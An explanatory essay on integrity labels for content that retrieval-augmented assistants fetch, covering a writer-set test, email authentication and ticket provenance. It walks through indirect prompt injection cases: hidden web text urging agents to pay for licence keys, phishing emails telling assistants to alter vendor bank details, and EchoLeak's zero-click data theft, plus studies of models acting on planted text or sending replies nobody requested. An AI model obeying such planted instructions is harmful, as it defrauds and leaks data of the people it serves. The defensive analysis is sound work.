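# Assigning trust labels to content sources in retrieval-augmented systems

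## What a trust label is and why retrieval systems need one

A trust label, which security researchers also call an integrity label, is a tag on a piece of content that records how far people with no authority over a system could have influenced that content. Retrieval-augmented systems need these labels because they fetch documents or records and put them in a language model's input before the model answers or acts. A typical example is a company assistant that reads the wiki, an employee's mailbox, support tickets and web search results, and can send email and change records. Colleagues wrote some of that text, customers and strangers wrote the rest, and a few of the strangers may have written theirs to influence the assistant. Labels let the software around the model limit which actions a stranger's text can trigger.

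### From query to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software collects raw content from the sources, cuts it into short passages, and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that puts passages of similar meaning close together. It stores the passages and their embeddings in an index. When an employee asks what the company promised a customer about delivery dates, the system computes an embedding for the question, finds the passages nearest to it, often re-sorts them with a second model, and keeps the best few. It then combines those passages with the question and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, into a single input. The model generates its answer from this input. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count six stages from source to response and point out that an attacker who can influence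 the content or the search does not need to touch the model or the prompt that the user sees.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that runs in assistants that can act. The model may return a request to call a tool, such as one that searches the mailbox or sends an email, with arguments the model supplies. The application decides whether to run the call. If it does, it appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The application stores the conversation as separate messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but joins them into one string before every query to the model.

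The difference between the user's words and a stranger's mostly disappears in that string. A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, describes its input as one undifferentiated sequence of them. The string does contain markers for the roles, and developers train models to give a user's turn more weight than a tool's result. But the markers are tokens too, and the weighting is a learned tendency that the software doesn't enforce. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, concludes that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source.

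The application fetches each passage, so the passage's source is available at that point. A trust label keeps that information from being lost.

### Indirect prompt injection

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which malicious instructions in external content, such as a document, web page, email or tool result, enter the prompt through the application's own logic. The user types nothing unusual. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, the user may not have to type anything at all, as with an assistant that sorts mail as it arrives.

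In April 2026 Google published a scan of the public web that found a site whose source code contained an invisible request that AI agents change their conversational tone. Suppose the company assistant retrieves that page while an employee is checking a supplier's opening hours. The assistant gives the correct hours, but in an odd tone. This is harmless, but somebody with no account on the system has changed its output by editing their own page. An instruction to forward an invoice would reach the assistant in the same way.

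Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, where a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. Use of the term has since drifted. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a page from an email security company, calls an attack "direct" when an email contains instructions for an agent and "indirect" when hidden text is meant to sway a security tool's verdict on the email. Under Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's definition, both are indirect because the instructions arrive inside content.

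### What "trusted source" can mean

People call a source trusted for largely unrelated reasons. They may mean that no outsider could have altered the text (integrity), that only certain people can read it (confidentiality), or that it is usually right (reliability). An encyclopedia page that anyone can edit may well be reliable, but it has neither integrity nor confidentiality. If a deployer marks the page as trusted because it is usually right, anyone with a web browser can write into the assistant's input by editing it.

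| Content | Could an outsider have influenced it? | Who may read it? | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia page open to public editing | Yes | Anyone | Usually |
| Support ticket with a customer's account details | Yes | Support staff | Unknown |
| Old expenses policy that only the finance team can edit | No | All staff | No, the rules have changed |
| The company's own published price list | No | Anyone | Yes |

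Integrity and confidentiality are the easiest pair to confuse because they often coincide. Costa and colleagues give the textbook contrast between a search of a corporate database, which returns confidential and trusted information, and a search of the public web, which returns public and untrusted information. A single scale from "inside" to "outside" would fit both cases, but not an employee's mailbox, which is confidential but untrusted because few people may read it and anyone who knows the address can add to it.

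This is why Costa and colleagues track confidentiality and trust with separate labels. A confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers. When the system combines two documents, only people in both sets may read the result. The trust label concerns writers, and identifying them for a given source takes separate work.

Neither label indicates whether a statement is true. If the assistant quotes the old expenses policy, the employee gets a wrong answer even though no attacker touched the source. This is a maintenance problem, and changing the trust label would not fix it.

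### The attacker that trust labels assume

Trust labels are useful against an attacker who can tamper with the content a system retrieves. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the model, the system messages and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy. Their attacker cannot watch the model's inputs and outputs directly, but can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls, such as a visit that shows up in a website's analytics. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe much the same attacker, whom they call the external-content adversary, as someone who controls web pages, PDFs, emails, tickets or code repositories that the system may later retrieve. They list provenance labels, which record where content came from, among the defences.

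They also describe six other kinds of attacker, and source labels are little use against several of them. For example, a dishonest administrator can change the labels, and someone who has tampered with the model file doesn't need the documents. The assumption about tool descriptions is also worth checking in practice, because Willison worries that users now mix tools from many suppliers, each of which writes text that goes into the prompt.

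The attacker is still strong within these limits. An attacker can plant a passage without guessing the exact question that will retrieve it. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 study attacks on a range of unknown future queries or on records the attacker has yet to discover, and 42 study attacks that work mainly by planting content before retrieval. Provenance checks belong at that stage, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers propose defences that act mainly there. Most of the defence work starts after the planted text is in the index. These counts measure only where researchers have been looking, but the gap is large.

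### When the label matters most

How much damage a planted instruction can do depends on what else the system can reach. Willison names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. Sending email, requesting a web address, loading an image, and showing the user a link to click all count as outside communication, because any of them can carry stolen text out. One connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, combined all three capabilities. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

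Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such theft between 2023 and mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the stolen data left, but the models still tended to follow planted text.

How much the same label matters depends on the system. If a chatbot answers questions from public documentation and has no tools, an instruction slipped into a page gives a reader a bad answer, and marking the page as untrusted changes little. The company assistant has all of Willison's capabilities at once, so the label on a web page or an email can determine whether private mail is sent outside the company.

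His combination covers only data theft, but an assistant that can edit a supplier's bank details can lose the company money without leaking any private documents. The wider category is the consequential action, a tool call with effects outside the conversation. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of those emails comes from an attacker and asks the agent to send something else from the mailbox to an outside address. A filter might catch this email, whereas a system with labels treats it as low-integrity and refuses to send mail to an external address from any context that contains it, however the model interprets the text. Such rules are called information-flow control. Labels can also help the model itself through spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell where it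 came from.

### Attacks in circulation

The cases on Willison's list came from researchers. In 2026 security companies also found planted instructions that fraudsters appear to have written, first in web pages and then in email.

In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documented two campaigns. One used a site that posed as documentation for a Python library and had been tuned to rank high in search results. The site used off-screen text and metadata meant for search engines to tell AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to clear an error. Zscaler's researchers built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them. It is unclear whether any real agent has paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money but, SC Media reported, not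 in the small amount the page requested. Zscaler thinks the wallet may have been used in earlier scams. The site also took cards, but there are no figures for card payments.

The other campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text declaring the fake site authoritative. None of the 26 models mistook the fake site for the real one when they were given both. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 made the mistake when it saw the fake among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it when it saw the fake alone. Both models relied partly on credentials that the attacker had written into the page, which would not have affected a label based on the domain.

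The email reports followed in October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the security company Barracuda on messages that target both an employee and an AI assistant. The employee sees an attachment and its password, while the assistant may receive hidden text telling it to present the message as legitimate or urgent. In one invoice email, hidden text told the summarising AI to add a fake priority task to change a vendor's payment details. Another sample came from a public-sector domain, had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and carried a favourable spam score. A deployer who took a good sender reputation as a sign of integrity would have labelled it wrongly. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no assistant that followed such instructions. *Phishing emails are baiting your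 AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) notes that whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how each tool extracts the email.

On 22 October, Sublime Security observed a second campaign, which sent fake invoices for around $88,000, mostly to financial controllers. The emails contained an invisible instruction to forward the message and its attachment to an accounts-payable address inside the target company. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that when Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting it. Trent lists no model that forwarded the invoice.

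Other findings from the same year suggest that attacks on assistants were still a small part of the traffic. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing tried to get security tools to return a harmless verdict. Microsoft (2026) looked for hidden instructions by searching email for invisible characters, and the count rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages its researchers sampled contained no instructions to an AI. The senders were splitting words like "funding" to evade spam filters. Google's scan, which drew on an archive with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, found mostly pranks, attempts at search promotion and notices to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft were crude. Detections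 in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no underlying counts, and the archive leaves out most social media.

The best evidence that a deployer could rely on a good model alone comes from Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. He invited the public to email his assistant and extract a secret file. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 messages, and the secret never leaked. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist injection, with only a few lines of security instructions. But the messages were not independent draws from the attacks a company will face, so the result does not establish the success rate of below about 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence, that zero successes in 6,000 would otherwise imply. The assistant was instructed not to reply, so attackers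 had little to learn from. Obvious attacks early in a batch made it more cautious with later emails, until Irarrázaval gave each email a fresh context. Around the 500th message, it had also written in its memory that the traffic looked like a coordinated security exercise, a clue that an assistant handling an ordinary mailbox would not have.

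## Deciding whether an attacker can influence a source

Before labeling a source, deployers have to find out whether anyone outside the group trusted to direct the assistant could have added text to it, changed its existing text, or caused a particular piece of it to come up in a search. They have to check each source's permission settings, integrations and account lists, because reading the content isn't enough to tell who could have influenced it.

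### The writer-set test

The procedure is mostly an ordinary access review, with additions for copied text and for search.

1. List everyone who can create or edit an item in the source. Include people who can only comment on it, attach a file to it or choose its name, because comments, attachments and file names can all end up in a retrieved passage.
2. Find everything that people or programs import, forward or synchronise into the source, and add everyone who could have written that.
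3. Add every software agent that writes to the source, along with the writers of whatever the agent reads.
4. Ask whether an outsider could make an item of their choosing rank first in search.
5. Compare the result with the group trusted to direct the assistant.

The people and programs on the list after step 3 are the source's writer set. The source is attacker-influenceable if even one member of this set is outside the trusted group. For example, a page with 300 trusted editors and one outside commenter is attacker-influenceable.

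Under step 2, writer sets grow as text is copied between sources. In one of the labelling schemes that Costa and colleagues define, the trust label is the set of possible writers, and a text that combines two others gets the union of their labels. If Ana, Ben and Carla can write to one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev can write to another, any of the four could have contributed to a page that quotes both.

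People tend to forget step 3 because a bot's account looks like an internal account. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, sets a strict rule that any location the agent writes to inherits the merged labels of everything the agent read beforehand. Suppose the company assistant reads a supplier's website and then updates the supplier's wiki page. The website's author now belongs to the wiki page's writer set, even though the page history shows only the assistant. Without such a rule, an attacker could make untrusted text look trusted by getting the assistant to copy it.

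Step 4 fits the formula less neatly because someone can push a page up the rankings without writing it. The simplest fix is to treat anyone who can choose which item the search returns as a writer of that result. Control over the choice can matter even when trusted people wrote every page. For example, if the assistant takes its search words from a customer's ticket, the customer can pick words that bring up an old, more generous refund policy. Adding the customer to the writer set changes little here because the ticket is already in the model's input, but it changes more if the system discards the ticket and keeps only the policy.

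The test also depends on T, which someone has to define because it can't be read from a system's settings. In *Kairos*, the policy declares which parties and locations are trusted, and even the user's own task is trusted only if declared so. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, leaves the policy to an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer, and adds that outside content can never expand permissions by itself. A deployer may well want to trust different groups for different actions. For example, it might trust all employees to influence an answer about the holiday calendar, but only the finance team to influence a change to a supplier's bank details.

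Whether an attacker can influence a source depends on who could write to it, regardless of who usually does. Any stranger with a mailbox's address can write to it, even if it has held only colleagues' messages for a year. The usual pattern helps predict the next ordinary message, but it is a poor guide to an attack because the attacker decides when to break it. Costa and colleagues applied the same logic when they labelled the data in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks and attacks for AI agents. They labelled all email bodies untrusted if even one attack in the benchmark used an email body. They noted that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses and that a deployer could reasonably trust more than they did, but they wanted a clear baseline.

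### The company assistant's four sources

Suppose the company has 400 employees. All of them can edit the wiki except its finance section, which only 12 people can change. A connector also posts customer feedback on the wiki's product pages. Let T be all 400 employees, which is a generous assumption for the assistant's four sources.

| Source | Who can write to it directly? | Whose text arrives by copying? | Can an outsider get a chosen item to the top? | Is every writer an employee? |
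|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki, finance section | 12 finance staff | Nobody's | Only by supplying the search words | Yes |
| Wiki, other pages | All 400 employees | Customers', through the feedback connector | Yes, through the feedback | No |
| Mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | Authors of anything colleagues forward | Yes, by matching a likely question | No |
| Support tickets | Customers and support staff | Authors of quoted emails and attachments | Yes, by matching a likely question | No |
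| Web search results | Anyone who can publish a page | Commenters on other people's pages | Yes, by tuning a page for search | No |

The mailbox, the tickets and the web fail, as expected. The wiki fails only because a single connector brings feedback into it, so an access list showing only employees would have wrongly suggested that it passes. If the company removed the connector or sent the feedback to a separate space, the rest of the wiki would pass, provided that no agent copies outside text into it.

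If, for changes to bank details, T contains only the 12 finance staff, the general wiki fails with or without the connector, because 388 of its editors are outside T.

### Compromised accounts

So far the test assumes that an account's owner wrote everything posted from it. GitHub's product for running AI agents on code repositories shows what happens when that assumption fails. The product removes content below a chosen trust level before it reaches the agent, judging each item by its author's relationship to the repository and by whether a maintainer has approved it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments are still labeled "approved".

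How much this matters depends heavily on the number of accounts. Suppose each account has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that the chances are independent. The figure is only an illustration; real rates vary with the company and the kind of account. The chance that at least one of n accounts falls is then

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

For the 12 finance editors, this comes to about 6%. For all 400 employees it is about 87%, and it passes 50% at roughly 140 accounts. On these numbers, an attacker will probably be able to write to the general wiki at some point in most years. Any text the attacker plants can remain after the break-in ends, since resetting a password doesn't remove it.

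The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that accounts are compromised independently. One phishing campaign reaches many inboxes on the same morning, and a breach of the single sign-on service could open every account together. If each account's chance stays at 0.5%, this clustering makes a year with at least one compromise less likely but a bad year much worse. If either all the accounts are compromised together or none is, the chance of at least one compromise is 0.5% for either group. For the 12 editors, that chance can't exceed 12 × 0.5% = 6% however the compromises are related, so the estimate is already near its ceiling. For 400 accounts, it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%, depending on how the compromises are related.

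An attacker who controls one employee's mailbox can spread the compromise by writing to colleagues from a real internal address, which pushes the individual rate above 0.5%. The rate also varies between accounts. An administrator is a more attractive target than an intern, and there may be no one to notice a strange login on an account that has been unused since a contractor left.

This makes "internal" a bad label. The finance section and the general wiki are equally internal, yet their chances of hosting an attacker in a given year differ by a factor of about 15 under the simple model. Products still use the word as a yes-or-no property. According to the reference documentation for its filter, GitHub counts every item in a private repository as approved. If the owner sets no trust level, public repositories automatically get a filter at the "approved" level, while private and internal ones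 get none. This default is defensible because a private repository has an access list and a public issue tracker doesn't. But the default is the same for a repository with 12 members and one with 400, and it doesn't account for a connector that copies customers' text into either.

The built-in list of trusted bots that GitHub Next describes raises a similar problem. Content from these bots, which include GitHub's own Copilot and Dependabot, automatically counts as approved. If a listed bot copies a stranger's text into its own comment, the label is based on the bot's account, whereas *Kairos*'s rule would base it on the stranger.

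### Distrusting everything or grading by source

Some people would skip most of this work by treating everything the system retrieves as untrusted, wherever it came from. Then nobody needs to draw up writer sets or keep them current.

This is roughly the default for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how those models should behave, gives no authority to quoted text, attachments or tool outputs unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates it. In describing how it trains for this, OpenAI ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, and expects models to ignore malicious instructions in tool outputs.

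The default has a principled justification. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that the author of a web page may decide what the page contains but has no right to redefine the task of a user whose assistant reads it. The same reasoning applies to a colleague's wiki page. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats indirect prompt injection as a way around authorisation. Content enters as data, but the model handles it as an instruction from the user, so the attacker exercises the user's authority. On that view, switching to a more reputable source doesn't fix the fault, because the text should never have gained authority.

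There is also a practical argument, which I find harder to dismiss, is that mistakes in grading are dangerous.

 

If deployers overlook a connector that outsiders can write to, the system will treat outsiders' content as trusted, and nothing will look wrong until someone exploits the mistake. Better identity checks don't remove this risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a signature or an authenticated account establishes where content came from but must not automatically make it trusted, because authentic content can still be unsafe or wrong.

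Grading also takes effort. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 59 papers and 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Eight of the papers proposed some form of trust labelling, but none of the systems offered it to users. Wang and colleagues attribute this to users not normally thinking about where data came from in such fine detail. GitHub's filter appears to be such a feature, so the count may be out of date or may have missed it. The finding also concerns labels that users assign themselves, whereas a deployer who reviews four sources and revisits them when an integration changes has an easier job.

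One argument for grading sources by trust is that distrusting them all equally also blocks legitimate content. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the department head really approved it. A defence that prevents the assistant from using anything in the email will stop a fraudulent claim, but it will also ignore a genuine approval. They argue informally that every fixed rule has this problem, because an attacker can always supply a false context that would justify the action if it were true, and a defender who rejects all such contexts will reject some true ones.

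Ordinary work often requires an agent to act on instructions found in data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the examples of learning to use a programming interface from its documentation and following a link because a page says where to look. Costa and colleagues tested a basic agent that let everything it read affect the label of the whole conversation. With no attacker present, the agent completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks when nothing enforced the labels and 37.5% when a policy did. The drop is smaller with more careful designs, but this result gives an idea of how much crude distrust can limit an agent when its work depends on outside text.

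Grading lets the restriction vary with the source. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) states the principle that when a model reads untrusted data, its privileges should fall to those of the data's source. The assistant could then do only what a customer may do after reading that customer's ticket, but would keep many more privileges after reading a page by the finance team.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument also weakens the case for grading sources, since a rule that trusts a source will admit whatever an attacker manages to put there. Their experiments give a good reason to distrust email in particular. An email assistant fell for fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but for 96.7% when the attacker could keep adjusting the false context. A model can't be relied on to tell a true approval from a false one, because the email doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

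The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. The *Model Spec* gives sources no authority by default, then trusts some more than others. A file of instructions for agents in the current project directory probably deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. It seems sensible for a deployer to do the same, treating everything retrieved as untrusted at first and making exceptions for particular actions when a source passes the writer-set test. Forgetting a source then causes some inconvenience rather than a financial loss.

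### When the user says to follow a document

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to set up a new supplier by following the onboarding page on the wiki. The request is reasonable, but it requires the assistant to follow instructions in retrieved content, which a defence against injection is supposed to prevent.

Under strict uniform distrust, the assistant can read the page and describe the steps, but it cannot change a record. Costa and colleagues saw this in the AgentDojo banking tasks, many of which ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. Reading the file lowered the conversation's trust label, and the policy then blocked the agent from scheduling the payment or updating the user's details. They count these failures as intended, which is right if a stranger could have written the file. But if the employee's own finance team wrote it, the employee has to carry out the steps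 by hand and may look for a way to turn the policy off.

The opposite mistake is to treat the request as covering whatever the page contains. Wang and colleagues call this mis-authorisation, where the user's own wording gives the agent permission to follow instructions that an attacker planted. The employee meant the page as they remembered it, and somebody may have edited it since.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes a similar case. A user asks the assistant to apply new security procedures from an internal wiki, but an attacker has added steps to the page that switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The approved response is to point out the odd steps and ask before doing anything. This works when the planted instruction looks suspicious, but a changed bank account number on a supplier page looks like any other, so the model has no reason to stop.

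Grading doesn't depend on the model detecting anything suspicious. If the onboarding page is in the finance section, its 12 writers are all people the company already trusts to change supplier records, so the assistant can go ahead. If the page is in the general section, where customer feedback also arrives, the assistant can draft the changes and wait for the employee to confirm them. This still fails if an attacker has taken over one of the 12 accounts, so a company might want to require confirmation for changes to bank details in either case.

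A deployer can also make the permission narrower than the whole page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes endorsement, in which an authorised decision lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, while the usual checks continue to run. Here the employee could endorse the version of the page they have just read, only for creating a supplier record. The endorsement would not cover a later edit or a step about forwarding mail.

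### Material and authority

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), which tests whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, draws the distinction that the onboarding example depends on. It separates content that is only material for a task from content that has authority over the task because someone entitled to grant that authority has done so. In its example, a system requires an assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker before carrying out a user's request. The checker's output arrives through a tool, as a web page does, but the assistant should obey it because the system delegated that decision to the checker. A document that merely claims to contain an authoritative decision does not gain authority by arriving through the same tool.

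Passing the writer-set test does not make a page an instruction. The finance section may contain last year's procedure, a draft, and a page about what to do if the office floods. No outsider could have tampered with these pages, but the assistant still should not carry them out until the employee or the operator asks. An employee can also tell the assistant to follow a page that the public can edit. That request delegates authority to the page, but it doesn't establish who wrote it. Before a consequential action, the system needs to know both who could have written the page and whether the employee or the operator asked the assistant to follow it.

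Users also can't delegate authority they don't have. If an employee isn't allowed to change bank details, pointing the assistant to a page that contains the steps shouldn't authorize it to change them.

Models vary widely in how well they treat content as information rather than as instructions. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations and found that, on average, the models followed the higher-ranking instruction in 84.6% of cases when a user's request conflicted with the system's rules, and in 69.6% when the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the tool conflicts with every wording of the planted instruction, while Qwen 3 235B stayed below 10%. A deployer who switches models could therefore lose most of the protection against planted instructions, even if the trust labels stay the same.

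Training a model to resist injections doesn't necessarily teach it the distinction either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed only in one clause, which in one version claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant shouldn't have replied to any of the emails. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of those that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim raised each model's reply rate by only a few percentage points. The main failure was more basic, in that both models sent replies the user hadn't asked for.

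Two classifiers built to detect injections did about as well as chance at telling the versions apart, which isn't surprising because nothing in an email proves whether its claim of approval is true. For the travel refund, the company assistant would do better to treat the email as material and check for the approval in a system where only department heads can record one.

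## Labelling email, support tickets and public issues

Mailboxes, ticket forms and public issue trackers let strangers write to the company, so they fail the writer-set test by design, and everything in them starts out untrusted. Applying that label to a whole message is often too crude, because a single message usually has several authors. An email includes a quoted thread and an attachment along with the sender's own words, and a ticket mixes customers' complaints with employees' notes. The deployer has to know who wrote a part before raising its label, but the systems that store these messages often don't record that.

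### What email authentication establishes

The original email protocol doesn't check senders, so a program can put any address in the From line. Three later standards add checks that rely on records a domain's owner publishes in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the server connecting to it is on the list for the domain in the return address, which readers rarely see. A message can therefore pass SPF with the attacker's domain in the return address and a bank's domain in the From line.

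With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server hashes the body and some of the headers, signs the hash with a private key, and attaches the signature and the name of the signing domain. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from DNS. If the signature is valid, a server with that domain's key signed the message, and the signed parts haven't changed since. The signing domain can differ from the one in the From line.

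DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these results to the address that the reader sees:

DMARC pass = (SPF passes for a domain that matches the From line) or (DKIM passes for a domain that matches the From line)

The domain's owner also publishes a request that receivers either deliver failing messages as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

Passing SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks connects a message only to a domain. If the domain belongs to a supplier, the sender could be any person or program that can send through the supplier's servers. On a free webmail service, it could be anyone who opens an account. An attacker who registers a domain one letter away from the supplier's can set up all three standards correctly and pass every time.

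A pass also does not show that the account's owner was using the account. If someone has stolen a supplier's password, the supplier's real server will sign the thief's mail as usual. An AI assistant can cause the same problem without any theft. Microsoft describes an application that an attacker tricks into sending phishing links to the user's colleagues, and notes that these messages would pass the standard spoofing checks because they come from the user's account. The company assistant can send email, so a message from a colleague's authenticated address may contain text that a stranger got the assistant to write.

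A DKIM signature shows only that nobody changed the text after the server signed it, but it is easy to misread as an endorsement of the content. The signature's hash normally covers the whole body, including the quoted thread and the attachments, so if an employee forwards a stranger's message, the company's server signs the stranger's words together with the employee's.

A failed SPF or DKIM check doesn't prove much either. Legitimate mail can fail SPF when the server that forwards it isn't on the original domain's SPF list, and it can fail DKIM when a mailing list adds a footer, which breaks the signature.

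### One message, field by field

Suppose Marta, who works for a freight supplier, replies to an old thread with an employee and attaches an invoice. The assistant retrieves the message when the employee asks what the company owes.

**Authenticated sender.** The company's mail server writes the results of its checks into a header. An attacker can add a fake version of this header before sending a message, so the assistant's software should use only the one that the company's server added. That makes the domain reliable. The part before the @ sign is only as reliable as the supplier's control over its users. It can also contain up to 64 characters of text that somebody chose, so the software can look up the address in the supplier database and give the model a supplier number instead.

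The **display name**, such as "Marta", is free text that DMARC doesn't check, so an attacker can set it to the name of the company's finance director.

**Subject.** The sender also writes the subject, which needs some care because an assistant can read it without opening the message. An assistant that lists the subjects of the last 50 emails has already read text from everyone who sent one. The same applies to the file names of attachments.

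**Body.** An outsider wrote it, whether that was Marta or someone using her account.

**Quoted reply.** Marta could have edited the thread quoted below her message before sending it, including what appears to be the employee's own email from last month and the line giving its author and date. An attacker could add a sentence to the employee's earlier message, such as an agreement to pay a new account. If the assistant needs that message, it should fetch the original from the employee's sent mail.

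Marta may not have written the attached invoice. If a subcontractor sent her the PDF, that subcontractor belongs to its writer set, and any text they hid in the file would arrive from Marta's uncompromised account with a valid signature.

The date a mail program displays often comes from a header that the sender's software wrote. Each server that handles the message adds its own line with a time, but a sender can forge the earlier lines. The line from the company's own server gives a reliable arrival time, which matters if the assistant has to decide whether an invoice came in before a deadline.

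Marta's message contains two facts she could not freely choose, the domain it came from and the time it arrived, but the assistant cannot tell from either whether to pay her.

### EchoLeak: an email that reached internal data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files, internal sites and chat history. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, stole data from it with a single email, which could come from any address. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, its search retrieved the planted email alongside internal material. Copilot then put sensitive data into a web address, and the employee's browser requested that address automatically. The researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to click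 anything.

The attackers couldn't foresee the questions, so they wrote one long email with sections on common personnel subjects. They assumed the system would split it into passages and that different questions would match different passages. This worked across various topics. One email can occupy many places in the index, so having only a little outside mail there isn't much protection.

The mistake was to assume that a tool open only to employees would receive input only from employees. Ravia calls the result a "scope violation", in which an email from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the email got past it because the instructions were worded as if for the human recipient. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. This email's origin was much easier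 to establish, since the mail system had received it from outside. DMARC wouldn't have helped, because the attack didn't depend on a forged sender.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything. Ravia writes that Microsoft also confirmed no customers were affected. EchoLeak was therefore a working demonstration against a widely used product.

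Blocking the routes by which data leaves hasn't ended the problem. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the incident, lists the defences the attack bypassed, including the classifier, link removal and the list of web domains the page could contact. Microsoft's general account of its defences, which doesn't mention EchoLeak, describes blocking these routes and looking for variants of each one. On 3 December 2026 the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click chains that steal data from Copilot, again using email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak.

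### How a stranger's text gets an employee's name

An email from outside at least looks like one. Text that arrives through a web form can lose that appearance within minutes. Suppose a customer of the example company fills in the public support form:

1. The form's software creates a ticket. The "created by" field shows the software's own account, and the customer's name is whatever the customer typed.
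2. An automatic rule finds the word "refund", assigns the ticket to the billing team, and copies the customer's description into an internal note. The note's author is the automation account.
3. A support employee pastes the description into a new ticket for the engineers. Its author is the employee.
4. A nightly job turns solved engineering tickets into a wiki page of known problems, which only staff can edit.

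The customer's words are now on an internal page, two systems away from the form, and the page's history lists no customer. Every system correctly recorded which account created the record, but the trust label depends on who wrote the words, and no system recorded that.

An automatic rule is easier to fix than pasting by hand, because a developer can make the rule copy the original comment's identifier and label along with the text. For text pasted by hand, the software could compare each internal note with the customer's comments in the same ticket and give the note the customer's label if they share a long run of words. This would miss a paraphrase, but an employee who retypes a complaint in their own words has at least read it, and retyping leaves out any hidden text that copy and paste would carry over.

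Support tickets need a trust label on each comment, based on its author, rather than one label for the whole ticket system. Suppose a customer writes in a ticket that a manager has approved a refund, and the manager adds a note saying that she hasn't. Labelling the whole system as trusted because it requires a login would give the claim and the note equal standing, and so would labelling it all as untrusted. With separate labels, the assistant can use the manager's note to decide about the customer's claim.

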